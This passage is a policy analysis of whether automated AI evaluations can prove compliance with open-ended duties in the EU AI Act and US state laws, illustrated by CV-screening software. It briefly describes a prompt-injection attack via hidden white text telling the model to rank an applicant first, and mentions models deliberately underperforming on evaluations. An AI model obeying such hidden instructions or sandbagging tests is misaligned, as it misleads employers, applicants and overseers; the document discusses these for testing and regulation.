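# Can Automated Evaluations Show Compliance with Open-Ended AI Risk-Management Duties?

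## What the duties ask for and what automated evaluations do

In an automated evaluation, software tests an AI system and scores the results, with little or no human judgement on each one. Developers rely heavily on these tests because a computer can get through thousands of cases in the time a person needs for a few. Lawmakers in the European Union and several US states have required developers to manage the risks of their systems. Most of these duties are open-ended, meaning that they use terms such as "appropriate", "reasonable" or "acceptable" and set no fixed threshold. People who work on AI regulation disagree about whether automated evaluations can show that a developer has met such duties. Some think they can, if the tests are good enough. Others give test results weight only as part of a wider written justification. Still others think that calling a risk acceptable is a judgement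 no test can make.

Suppose a company sells CV-screening software. An employer uploads a few hundred applications, a language model reads and ranks them, and a recruiter interviews the top candidates. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists "CV-sorting software for recruitment" among the high-risk uses, so the company is the provider of a high-risk system, meaning the party that develops it and places it on the market. The company has a dashboard showing that the software passes all forty of its tests. For example, it extracts job histories correctly, shortlists women at nearly the same rate as men, and ignores instructions that applicants have hidden in their CVs. An official from the national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale, then asks the company to show that it manages risk properly. The company would like to hand over the dashboard, but how far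 that would answer the request depends on what the law requires.

### Article 9, paragraph by paragraph

Article 9 of the EU AI Act sets out the duty. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, has ten paragraphs. Paragraph 1 requires the provider to establish, implement, document and maintain a "risk management system", which here means an organisational routine, not software.

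Paragraph 2 describes the routine as a "continuous iterative process" that runs through the product's whole life, with regular review and updating, and divides it into four steps. The provider first identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when customers use the product as intended. It then estimates and evaluates the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter rejecting everyone ranked below twenty without opening their CVs. Next, it checks data from the market for risks it missed. Finally, under point (d), it adopts "appropriate and targeted" measures against the risks it identified.

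Paragraph 3 limits the duties to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or adequate technical information. For example, an employer who throws out older applicants' CVs before uploading the rest creates a risk that redesigning the ranking model could not reduce. Paragraph 4 requires the provider to consider how its measures interact with the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, and to strike "an appropriate balance".

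Paragraph 5, the article's central provision, requires measures such that the residual risk (the risk that remains after the provider has taken them) "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system overall. It does not specify who judges, but in practice the provider does so first. Among the high-risk uses that the Act lists, only biometric systems involve outside assessment bodies, according to a recital (an explanatory paragraph) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act this summer. So the CV company assesses its own product before selling it, and an authority may disagree afterwards.

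Paragraph 5 also contains no scale. It sets no acceptable number of wrongly rejected applicants per thousand and gives no formula for combining the separate hazards into an overall risk. It requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks by design "in as far as technically feasible", mitigate and control those it cannot eliminate, and inform and, where appropriate, train the deployers, who in this case are the employers. Suppose the model passes the company's fairness test, but a simple change would halve the remaining gap between men and women. Because the duty is to reduce risks as far as technically feasible, the company should, on the face of the text, still make the change.

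Paragraph 6 requires providers to test in order to find the best measures. Testing must also ensure that the system performs consistently and complies with "the requirements set out in this Section". Anyone arguing that tests can show compliance will start from those words, but they are a little circular, because the section includes Article 9 itself. Read literally, testing must therefore ensure that the residual risk is one that somebody judges acceptable.

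Paragraph 7 allows tests in real-world conditions. Paragraph 8 requires testing before the product goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are appropriate to the intended purpose". A metric is a quantity to measure, and a threshold is the value that separates a pass from a fail. "Probabilistic" presumably means that the threshold refers to a rate or likelihood rather than a single case. The company chooses the pass mark itself, but it has to fix both the metric and the threshold in advance, so it cannot set them after seeing the score.

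An example with invented numbers shows how much room that leaves. Suppose the metric is the share of women whom the software shortlists, divided by the share of men. The company tests 2,000 CVs from each sex, and the software shortlists 400 women (20%) and 420 men (21%), a ratio of 0.95. If the threshold is "at least 0.90", the software passes. If the threshold is "at least 0.90 with 95% confidence", it fails, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.84 to 1.08. With 20,000 CVs from each sex and the same rates, the lower end rises to about 0.92 and the software passes the stricter test too. Each of these tests uses a prior defined metric with a probabilistic threshold. Article 9's only guidance on choosing between them, or on choosing 0.90 rather than 0.80 or 0.99, is the word "appropriate".

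Under the last two paragraphs, the provider must consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 (such as 16-year-olds who apply for apprenticeships) or other vulnerable groups, and a provider that already runs risk procedures under other EU laws may combine them with those required here.

So the Act requires tests but does not set the score a system must reach. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to supply some of the missing detail, and the Commission must issue guidelines on how Articles 8 to 15 apply. The guidelines will help, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models acknowledges.

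### When Article 9 begins to apply

The CV company has about a year before Article 9 applies to it. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU product-safety law already regulates. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

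The legislators delayed the rules because standards, common specifications and other guidance were late, and so were the national authorities. In the recital on the new dates, they concluded that going ahead without these would put the rules' effective application at risk and raise the cost of compliance too far. In other words, they did not think that the words "appropriate" and "acceptable" gave companies enough to work with.

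Under a transitional rule, if the company lawfully sells at least one unit of a given type and model before December 2027, it can keep selling that model without meeting Article 9 until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption may not last long for software built on a language model, since a vendor that switches to a newer language model has arguably changed the design.

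One similar open-ended duty already applies. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A general image generator can escape the ban if its provider has taken "reasonable and adequate" safety measures. Under the recitals of the European Union's regulation, measures are adequate if they align with the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output. The recitals also treat red-teaming and evaluation "for the purpose of assessing the system's compliance" as a legitimate reason to have a system generate abuse material. Lawmakers evidently expect providers to use testing to work towards compliance, but they have not set a numerical threshold for "sufficiently".

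### Duties on developers of the most capable models

Article 55 of the Act applies instead to companies that develop general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". The CV software may well run on such a model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines systemic risk as risk that is specific to these models' high-impact capabilities, significantly affects the EU market, and can spread at scale along the chain of businesses that build on the models. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

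The first duty in Article 55, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, is to evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, which means deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. The second is to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level. Evaluation is therefore a duty in its own right, and a developer that runs and documents good tests has mostly met it. That developer may still have done nothing about mitigation, and the article doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough. Developers can rely on a code of practice or a harmonised standard to show compliance. Under the second paragraph of *Article 55*, those that follow neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission,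 and "adequate" is also an open-ended term.

In the United States, the comparable duties come from state law. California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier models, the largest and most capable ones, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). No federal statute overrides these laws. The main attempts to override them in the past year were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, as the policy news site Broadband Breakfast reported in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

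California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It followed a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A California State Assembly committee analysis called SB 53's approach "very light-touch". The main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and take in over $500 million a year. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires such a developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to tell whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the review of the "adequacy of mitigations" before deployment.

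California sets no threshold of its own, so a developer that sets a lax one and keeps to it has complied with its framework. The developer must still publish summaries of its risk assessments, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the law exempts statements made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances". California mostly enforces consistency between what a developer has published and what it does. This consistency is easier to check than whether a risk is acceptable, but it is a much weaker finding.

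New York briefly had a law closer to the European approach. The RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, prohibited the deployment of a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk, according to the law firm Orrick in *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026). When she signed it, Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The new core duty, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1421 Transparency requirements* (2026), matches California's almost word for word, except that the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject. The amending bill on the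 New York State Senate site still mentions "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but in a non-binding statement of intent.

The new text applies from 1 January 2027. On 17 November, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce it, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the Act, so it may add more specific requirements.

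Colorado also removed an open-ended duty from the state law closest to the CV company's business. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers of systems for decisions such as hiring to use reasonable care. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements", Broadband Breakfast reported. Both states wrote an open-ended limit on risk into law and removed it within two years, while the EU has kept its own but postponed it.

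### The kinds of automated evaluation

The forty green lights on the company's dashboard do not all come from the same kind of test.

The most familiar kind of automated evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of inputs with a rule for scoring the answers, such as comparison with an answer key. Software feeds each input to the system, scores the output, and averages the scores. For the CV company, the inputs might be 5,000 old applications that recruiters have labelled as suitable or not, and the result is the share on which the system's output matches the recruiters' label. Or the inputs might be pairs of CVs that are identical except for the name at the top, and the result is the average difference in rank within a pair. In both cases the result is a single number, which is compared with a threshold to give a pass or a fail. People exercise their judgement before the benchmark is run,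 when they choose the cases and write the labels.

Automated red-teaming searches for failures. The developer supplies a description of the behaviour it does not want, a program that generates attacks (often another language model), a detector that recognises successful attacks, and a limit on the number of attempts. After each attack, the detector checks the response, and the attacking program uses the result to choose its next attempt. An obvious attack on software that ranks CVs is to add white text on a white background instructing the model to rank this applicant first. The search produces a list of the attacks that worked and a success rate. That rate depends on the attacker and the number of attempts as much as on the software, so "no successful attacks in 500 attempts" is hard to interpret without knowing how good the attacker was.

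Some outputs have no answer key. If the CV software writes a short explanation for each rejection, a string comparison cannot establish whether the explanation is fair. Developers then use an LLM judge, a large language model that scores outputs in place of a person. The judge receives the explanation and a rubric, usually along with the CV and the job advertisement. A rubric is a written list of criteria, such as "the reason refers to a requirement in the advertisement". The judge returns a score or a verdict, often with a few lines of reasoning. Benchmarks and red-teaming tools frequently use an LLM judge for scoring, so any error it makes affects their results.

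Continuous monitoring uses software to compute the same metrics each week from logs of real rankings made by the product in use. It produces a time series and sends an alert when a metric crosses a set threshold. It is the natural source for the step in Article 9(2) that draws on data from the market. The Commission must publish guidance on plans for such monitoring, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

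To compare shortlisting rates by ethnic origin, the company must know or infer applicants' ethnic origin, which EU data protection law treats as specially sensitive. Under Article 4a, added by the 2026 regulation, providers of high-risk systems may process such data to detect and correct bias, but only where this is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. They must keep the data from other parties and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The company may therefore need a legal justification before it can calculate a fairness metric, and "strictly necessary" is another term for which the law gives no numerical threshold.

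A document checker compares the provider's risk file, test plans and technical documentation with a list of requirements. The software, now usually a language model, looks for a passage that addresses each requirement and lists what it found and what is missing. It might report, for example, that the CV company's risk file has no entry on applicants under 18. This tests the provider's documents, not the AI system, but the result is a green or red light like the others and can appear on the same dashboard.

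### Property, process and judgement

Held against the text of Article 9, these tools bear on rather different things that a provider may have to prove.

One is a property of the system, meaning a fact about how it behaves, such as that the shortlisting ratio on this set of CVs is 0.95 or that the hidden-text attack worked 3 times in 500. Consistent performance, in paragraph 6, is a property. Benchmarks, red-teaming and monitoring all measure properties, and monitoring has the advantage of using real cases.

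Paragraphs 1 and 2 mostly concern a process that the company carries out over time. Evidence of that process includes dated test runs, successive versions of the risk file, and records of what staff did after each alert. A single good benchmark score doesn't show that anyone has reviewed the list of risks since the product launched. Software can collect and check much of the evidence, but it has more trouble telling a working process from a well-documented one. If the log shows that staff closed every alert within two days, they may have investigated each one or dismissed them all without investigating. California's requirement that developers implement and comply with their own frameworks is also largely about process, as is the duty in Article 55 to perform and document evaluations.

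The duties also call for sound judgements, both where paragraph 5 uses "acceptable" and wherever "appropriate" occurs. Showing that a judgement is sound means defending the reasons for it against somebody who might weigh the interests of rejected applicants differently. A document checker can confirm that the company wrote its reasons down. The sharpest disagreement about automated evaluations is over whether software can also establish that those reasons are good.

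A single requirement can raise questions of property, process and judgement at once, as the 0.90 threshold under paragraph 8 does. The dashboard shows whether the software's ratio exceeds the threshold, which is a question about a property. A timestamp will normally establish whether the company fixed the threshold before it ran the test, which is a question about process. Judgement is needed to decide whether 0.90 is appropriate for software that helps decide who gets a job interview. The company may have no more to support that choice than one line in a planning document, where an engineer wrote two years ago that 0.90 seemed about right.

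## The case that automated evaluations can show compliance

People who think software can show compliance mostly begin with the expectation that AI will do compliance work cheaply. Some add that regulators should then accept the output of good tools as evidence that a company has met its duties. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) gives the fullest legal version of the argument. Cullen O'Keefe, research director at the Institute for Law & AI, worries more that governments will regulate AI too late, while Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, worries more that they will regulate it too early. Both think cheap compliance would reduce their disagreement.

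### The work AI could take over

*Toward Compliance Zero* (Ohm, 2025) makes the boldest prediction about cost. Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, expects AI to bring the cost of compliance so close to zero that lawmakers can treat most regulations as imposing no compliance burden. He reasons that compliance is mostly simpler, more routine legal work, so the evidence that AI can do lawyers' work applies to it even more strongly.

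Ohm's main example is the EU AI Act, which critics call crippling. A language model can take in the whole Act at once and summarise its duties in seconds. Providers of high-risk systems must record the product's intended purpose, design specification and architecture, and language models are good at producing such documents from existing material. They can also analyse training data for signs of bias, draft instructions for customers, and find weaknesses in code. Video models can make training films for staff, who must have a sufficient level of "AI literacy" under the Act. He concludes that AI can at least partly automate every one of the Act's supposedly burdensome obligations, although he thinks cybersecurity will need human experts for some time.

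For the CV company, that would handle most of the paperwork. But Ohm defines the compliance burden as the effort of complying, including effort that takes judgement, and excludes any changes that a law forces on the product. Retraining the ranking model to treat women more fairly would fall outside his definition. He also expects some rules to be hard to automate, such as ambiguous rules and those that require people to consult each other, like a rule that a company's board must review a decision. Some sceptics think language models make too many mistakes for this work. Ohm replies that models that error-prone would need stricter regulation. That may be right, but it supports regulation without giving anyone a reason to trust the tools' output.

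O'Keefe and Frazier expect a larger share of the work to stay with people. They think AI will take over tasks done at a computer, including red-teaming, running safety benchmarks, much of cybersecurity, and some methods for training a model to behave as its developer intends. AI could also follow changes in the law, turn legal requirements into internal procedures, file transparency reports, train employees and write to regulators. It could not guard a data centre or replace the people in a test that by law needs human testers. It also could not shorten a waiting period set by law, such as a requirement that a developer hold back a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work) for six months.

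Neither Ohm nor O'Keefe and Frazier include deciding whether a remaining risk is acceptable among the tasks they list for AI. The closest task they list is turning legal requirements into internal procedures, which under Article 9 would include choosing numbers such as the CV company's 0.90.

### A law that waits for its tool

O'Keefe and Frazier want to use falling costs to settle the argument over timing. A legislature would pass a law now, but it would take effect only once AI could do most of the compliance work cheaply. They call this condition an automatability trigger.

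O'Keefe and Frazier illustrate this with an invented American statute that fines anyone who exports the weights of certain models without authorisation. The statute covers a model if the computing power used to train it cost more than $10 million and it would substantially help a person without advanced training in synthetic biology to engineer a pathogen. Help is substantial if it raises that person's chance of success by 50%, or halves the cost, compared with somebody who has only the internet. When the paper appeared, measuring such an effect relied heavily on human experts, whom a large firm could afford more easily than a small one.

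The statute would therefore take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce determines that an automated system can tell whether the statute covers a given model. The system's false positive and false negative rates must each be at most 1%. Every regulated firm must be able to use it on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per model. The system must also produce a summary of its analysis that people can easily interpret and review. The figures are placeholders for legislators to change.

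Error rates of 1% sound very strict, but what they mean depends on how many models the statute covers. Suppose that firms submit 1,000 models and the statute covers 20 of them. A tool that only just meets the standard would give these results on average:

| | Statute covers the model | Statute doesn't cover it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the model | 19.8 | 9.8 | 29.6 |
| Tool clears the model | 0.2 | 970.2 | 970.4 |
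| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 1,000 models, the tool correctly flags about 20 and wrongly flags about 10, so a third of its flags are false. This is a good reason to require a summary for human review. If the statute covered 200 of the models, the tool would correctly flag 198 and wrongly flag 8, so only 4% of its flags would be false. The tool is much more reliable when it clears a model. In the first case, only about one cleared model in 5,000 is actually covered, so the tool is more reliable for a developer that wants to prove its model harmless than the false flags suggest.

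But someone must first establish the tool's error rates. To be 95% confident that the tool misses at most 1% of covered models, a tester would need it to catch every model in a random sample of about 300 already known to be covered. Hopefully, 300 models that can help amateurs make pathogens will never exist, so a large enough sample may never be available. The tester would also need another way to identify covered models, probably the expensive human evaluations that the tool is supposed to replace. O'Keefe and Frazier also warn in a footnote that someone who wanted to build a model for engineering pathogens could use the tool's verdicts as a training signal.

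The tool in the sample clause decides only whether the statute covers a model. For this statute, that largely settles compliance, because a developer whose model falls outside it may export the weights freely. But the tool works because the legislators have already set a limit on how much help a model may give, and Article 9 contains no such figure. A similar tool for the AI Act could confirm that the CV company's product is high-risk, which the company already knows, without determining whether the residual risk is acceptable.

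O'Keefe and Frazier admit in a shorter Lawfare article, *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, that nothing in the trigger clause forces the Secretary to make the determination, so an administration that dislikes regulation could stall. In the podcast *Can AI Make AI Regulation Cheaper?*, Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) discussed one remedy, letting the law take effect after, say, three years even if no tool exists by then.

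A dangerous capability might also arrive before the compliance tool does. O'Keefe and Frazier accept this, but they think AI too weak to automate compliance probably poses less risk, at least where risk rises with a model's general abilities. Their reasoning is plausible for pathogens but doesn't apply to hiring, where a crude ranking model can discriminate as badly as a sophisticated one.

### From an approved tool to a presumption

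If officials can recognise a tool good enough to bring a law into force, they could also give legal weight to its use. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest several ways to reward companies that properly use an approved tool. The mildest is to inspect them less often or less intrusively. A stronger option is a rebuttable presumption, under which a regulator treats the company as compliant unless somebody shows otherwise. The strongest is a statute that makes proper use of the tool conclusive evidence of reasonable care, which would block negligence suits.

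The difference would matter to a rejected applicant. Suppose the CV software passes an approved test but marks people down for gaps in employment, which the test doesn't cover. If the pass created a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, an applicant with good evidence of this flaw could overcome it. If the pass were conclusive evidence of reasonable care, a negligence claim would fail despite that evidence.

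The AI Act already contains a presumption of this kind. A provider that follows an officially referenced harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers unless the contrary is shown. O'Keefe and Frazier draw their own comparison with the codes of practice under Article 55, which is fair up to a point. A code sets out what a developer should do, but someone still has to check whether the developer has done it. An approved tool would both set the requirements and determine whether the developer had met them, so a flaw in the tool would affect both.

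Under O'Keefe and Frazier's conditions, a company would lose the protection if it gave the tool incomplete or misleading information, or knowingly manipulated it into a favourable result. The tool should be hard to manipulate, and regulators would need to be confident that proper use "really would achieve the desired safety results in deployment settings". Ideally, several vendors would offer approved tools, since a single vendor could charge enough to cancel the savings.

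The tools on sale so far fall far short of showing compliance. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, examined 12 public tools advertised as helping companies with the Act. CV screening was one of their six test scenarios. They saw no tool check whether a user's answers were complete or consistent before it reached a legal conclusion. In one conversation, a chatbot classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. In another test, switching the underlying model from GPT-4o to GPT-5 reversed the conclusion about the same scenario. Only five of the 12 tools covered Article 9. Tao and colleagues tell companies to use such tools for initial orientation, "not as evidence of compliance".

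Eight of the 12 products were online questionnaires, which are far cruder than the AI agents that O'Keefe and Frazier have in mind. The study is therefore a stronger reason to distrust these products than to reject the proposal. But a much more capable tool would have the same problem with inputs, because it would still depend on the CV company to supply the right logs and might not detect that some were missing.

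The condition about deployment is harder to meet. A regulator who could be confident that every company passing the test had a safe product in real use would already have answered most of the question that the provider must answer under Article 9.

### Checks that keep up with the product

In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026), Bill Marino and Nicholas Lane of the University of Cambridge argue that people cannot keep pace with the AI systems they are supposed to assess. This argument would hold even if human compliance work cost nothing. A modern AI system may contain dozens of models, many from outside suppliers, and more training data than any team could read. Its developers also constantly modify it, so the system will probably have changed by the time the assessors finish. Marino and Lane conclude that only algorithms running throughout a system's life can keep it compliant.

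*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a company that ran an advisory chatbot in the Act's high-risk category for credit assessment. The chatbot looked up its answers in a store of 84,000 documents, which the company kept rebuilding without reassessing the risks. Over six weeks and three rebuilds, the rate of invented content in its answers to a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. Nobody had altered the model, and the company audited the system manually only once a quarter. Paul and Nandy's software compares a digital fingerprint of the document store with the one taken at the last assessment and requires a new assessment if they differ, and it detected the first rebuild. Article 9 calls risk management a "continuous iterative process", and this kind of check is better evidence of compliance with that duty than a report from the previous quarter.

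Marino and Lane want to go much further. Their blueprint has two parts, the Inspector and the Mechanic. The Inspector checks whether the AI system complies with the law. If it finds a fault, it sends a diagnosis to the Mechanic, which repairs the system and triggers another inspection. The cycle repeats until the Inspector finds no faults, and starts again at the next scheduled check. If the two get stuck in an endless loop, the overall program might pause the AI system.

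The Inspector needs current information on everything relevant to compliance, from training data to human oversight. Information from outside suppliers must also be verifiable, which is still an unsolved technical problem when the supplier won't grant access. The diagnosis must identify the faulty component and the provision it violates. A single overall score, such as the one from the AI Act benchmark suite COMPL-AI, would be too vague for the Mechanic to act on.

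The Inspector must also be fast and accurate. Marino and Lane worry most about false positives, meaning non-compliant systems that pass. O'Keefe and Frazier use the term for the opposite error, models that the tool wrongly flags. An auditor or a regulator could run the Inspector while the developer kept the Mechanic, so the verdict would come from outside the company.

The Mechanic would filter training data, retrain models and amend documents, within limits the developer sets on cost and lost performance. Marino and Lane want its repairs to be ready for use without a person testing them first. They acknowledge that many of the necessary repair tools don't exist yet.

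Parts of the blueprint have been built. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one AI agent looks for gaps in compliance and another ranks possible remedies. The paper tests the system on nine AI systems and presents it as a way to reduce experts' workload while keeping people involved. Paul and Nandy wrote 43 pass-or-fail checks for the Act. On the credit chatbot, these reproduced all eight problems that a manual audit had confirmed and cut the work from 72 hours to 18, of which people spent 14 reviewing the failures. The saving came mostly from automating evidence collection, and the remaining work was mostly interpretation.

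### Doing the task and proving the result

When AI does a compliance task, whether the result proves compliance depends on the duty. A company that must file a transparency report complies by filing an accurate one, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Many of the AI Act obligations that Ohm discusses are like this. Article 9(5), however, requires the company to reduce residual risk to an acceptable level, and a test report can only be evidence that it has done so.

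Ohm doesn't claim otherwise. He writes about the effort of complying, and his exception for ambiguous rules seems to cover a word like "acceptable". O'Keefe and Frazier don't claim otherwise in their main argument either. They call it "fairly modest" and argue only that AI progress will reduce compliance costs in some cases. In their proposal for presumptions, they ask lawmakers to link the result to compliance by statute. This is sensible because a presumption can tolerate some errors, provided that companies which pass nearly always comply and that others can still challenge the exceptions. Treating a result as conclusive evidence would require a much better tool, because no one could challenge those exceptions.

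Frazier's remarks in the podcast make the proposal harder to defend. Alan Zev Rozenshtein, the host, raised Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. Frazier answered that companies would have little incentive to distort their behaviour, because the tool would do their existing compliance work without necessarily rewarding them or relieving them of other rules. That answer works for a tool that only saves labour, but a presumption of compliance is a reward, and protection from negligence suits is a very large one. O'Keefe was more cautious, calling such problems endemic to setting measures and saying that legislators and regulators remain responsible for specifying the behaviour they want.

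Marino and Lane do treat the Inspector's result as settling compliance, since their process ends when the Inspector finds no fault. They acknowledge that this assumes software can encode compliance and that there is an objective right answer against which to grade the Inspector. They propose getting these answers from human experts, who would label complete snapshots of AI systems as compliant or not. AIReg-Bench, an existing test of language models, covers only excerpts from technical documentation. Marino and Lane concede that real grey areas in compliance would jeopardize the project's value and viability. The EU's lawmakers put such grey areas into Article 9 by using the words "appropriate" and "acceptable".

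Paul and Nandy's software deals with such words by requiring the company to declare a number and record where it came from. For resistance to attacks, the pass mark is either a minimum taken from a published benchmark or standard, or the level the company claimed in its technical documentation minus the largest drop it is prepared to tolerate, whichever is higher. If the company claimed that its system resists 95% of attacks, the tolerated drop is 3 percentage points, and the published minimum is 90%, the pass mark is 92%. An assessor can see all three inputs and dispute any of them. Paul and Nandy accept that a pass "certifies only the criteria encoded", and that their criteria reflect their own reading of the Act.

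The case for automated proof is therefore strongest when a public authority, not the company, chooses the numbers. Suppose the Commission approved a testing tool for shortlisting software, with a minimum ratio of 0.90 between women and men at 95% confidence. A pass would then show that the CV company had met a level the Commission considered acceptable, and the law could reasonably presume compliance on that point. The company would still have to look for risks that the tool doesn't test, and narrow the remaining gap where technically feasible. The authority would have to make a similar choice for every hazard and every kind of product, and defend it to the people who bear the risk. Frazier seems to accept that AI can't do this part. On the podcast with Rozenshtein and colleagues, he said that automated compliance "can only go so far", and that people would still have to discuss which risks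 and benefits they are willing to tolerate.

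## The case that tests count only within a wider written justification

Some argue that a developer should explain in writing why the remaining risk is acceptable and cite its test results as part of the evidence. The most developed version of this view is the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from over 1,000 companies, academics and other interested parties, and delivered it in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test frontier models.

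The chapter covers the duties that Article 55 places on developers of the most capable models. It doesn't apply to the CV company, but the company's managers could borrow its method for their own risk file. Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta isn't on the list.

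Article 55 leaves open how much mitigation is enough. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) allows a signatory to put a model on the market only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are "acceptable". The Code gives no number for acceptable risk, but it details how the developer must reach and defend that conclusion.

### Automated tests between full assessments

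Under Measure 1.2, a signatory keeps checking its model throughout development and use, and carries out a full risk assessment at certain points. "Lighter-touch" evaluations are enough for the continuous checks, and automated evaluations are the only example Samwald and colleagues give. The signatory decides when to run them, for example whenever training compute reaches a certain amount or the model gains access to a new tool, and justifies its choice. If the results are worrying, it investigates further or begins a full assessment. If they are good, it can carry on to the next check, but the results don't settle whether the risk is acceptable.

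The developer carries out the full assessment before putting the model on the market. It must revisit the assessment if it has reason to believe that its earlier justification no longer holds, and usually every six months for its most capable models, although it can reuse any parts that are still appropriate. Every signatory must consider four specific risks and look for others. The four are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.

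Suppose a developer is assessing whether criminals could use its model to attack hospitals' computers. Testing the model is only part of the work. The developer also studies past attacks, perhaps interviews security experts, maps the steps by which an attack could succeed, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. After release, it watches how people use the model. The estimate can be a percentage or a word such as "moderate".

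Automated tests can also be part of the full assessment. Measure 3.2 lists question sets and benchmarks as possible methods, alongside red-teaming and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. But the evaluations must be at least state of the art and must include open-ended testing, which here means exploring the model to look for unexpected behaviour. A fixed benchmark can't do this alone, because its designers chose the questions in advance.

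Appendix 3 adds three quality requirements. An evaluation has internal validity if its result is accurate within the test setting, which requires a large enough sample and a model that hasn't seen the answers in training. It has external validity if the result is a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Documenting how the test differs from real use is one way to support this. It is reproducible if other researchers get consistent results using the same data, code and conditions.

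The evaluators must also try at least as hard to bring out what the model can do as the criminals or other misusers they are worried about would. Otherwise a low score may only mean that they wrote poor prompts. They must minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms, too.

The evaluation team needs technical skill and knowledge of the risk. Samwald and colleagues suggest a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field as indications of this expertise. They consider at least 20 business days of evaluation appropriate for most risks and methods. The team also needs enough computing power to repeat its tests, and access to a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too. A developer that searches early and still can't find qualified ones may go ahead without them, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty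 when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

### Deciding that a risk is acceptable

For that decision, Measure 4.1 requires the developer to divide each of the four compulsory risks into measurable tiers, based at least on the model's capabilities. The developer must include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It must explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why using them this way ensures that the risk is acceptable. It must also add a safety margin to allow for errors in the assessment, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that people get round.

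Suppose a developer decides that its current safeguards are adequate for any model that solves less than 50% of a set of difficult hacking tasks, and its new model solves 38%. Its earlier models gained about 8 percentage points after release as users found better ways to prompt them, and the evaluators think they may have missed another 6 points for lack of time. Adding this 14-point margin brings the score to 52%, so the model needs stronger safeguards before release.

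The developer chose the 50% limit, and both adjustments are its own estimates. The only requirement for the size of the margin is that it be "appropriate", which the Code's glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. The chapter, like Article 9, lets the developer set the numbers, but it requires the developer to defend them to a regulator.

The developer makes this defence in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Under Measure 7.2, the report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. It must also set out the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold and explain how the developer decided to go ahead. The report also includes the test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant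 evaluation. Officials can use these samples to check whether a score means what the developer claims, and can ask for more.

### When a model is "similarly safe"

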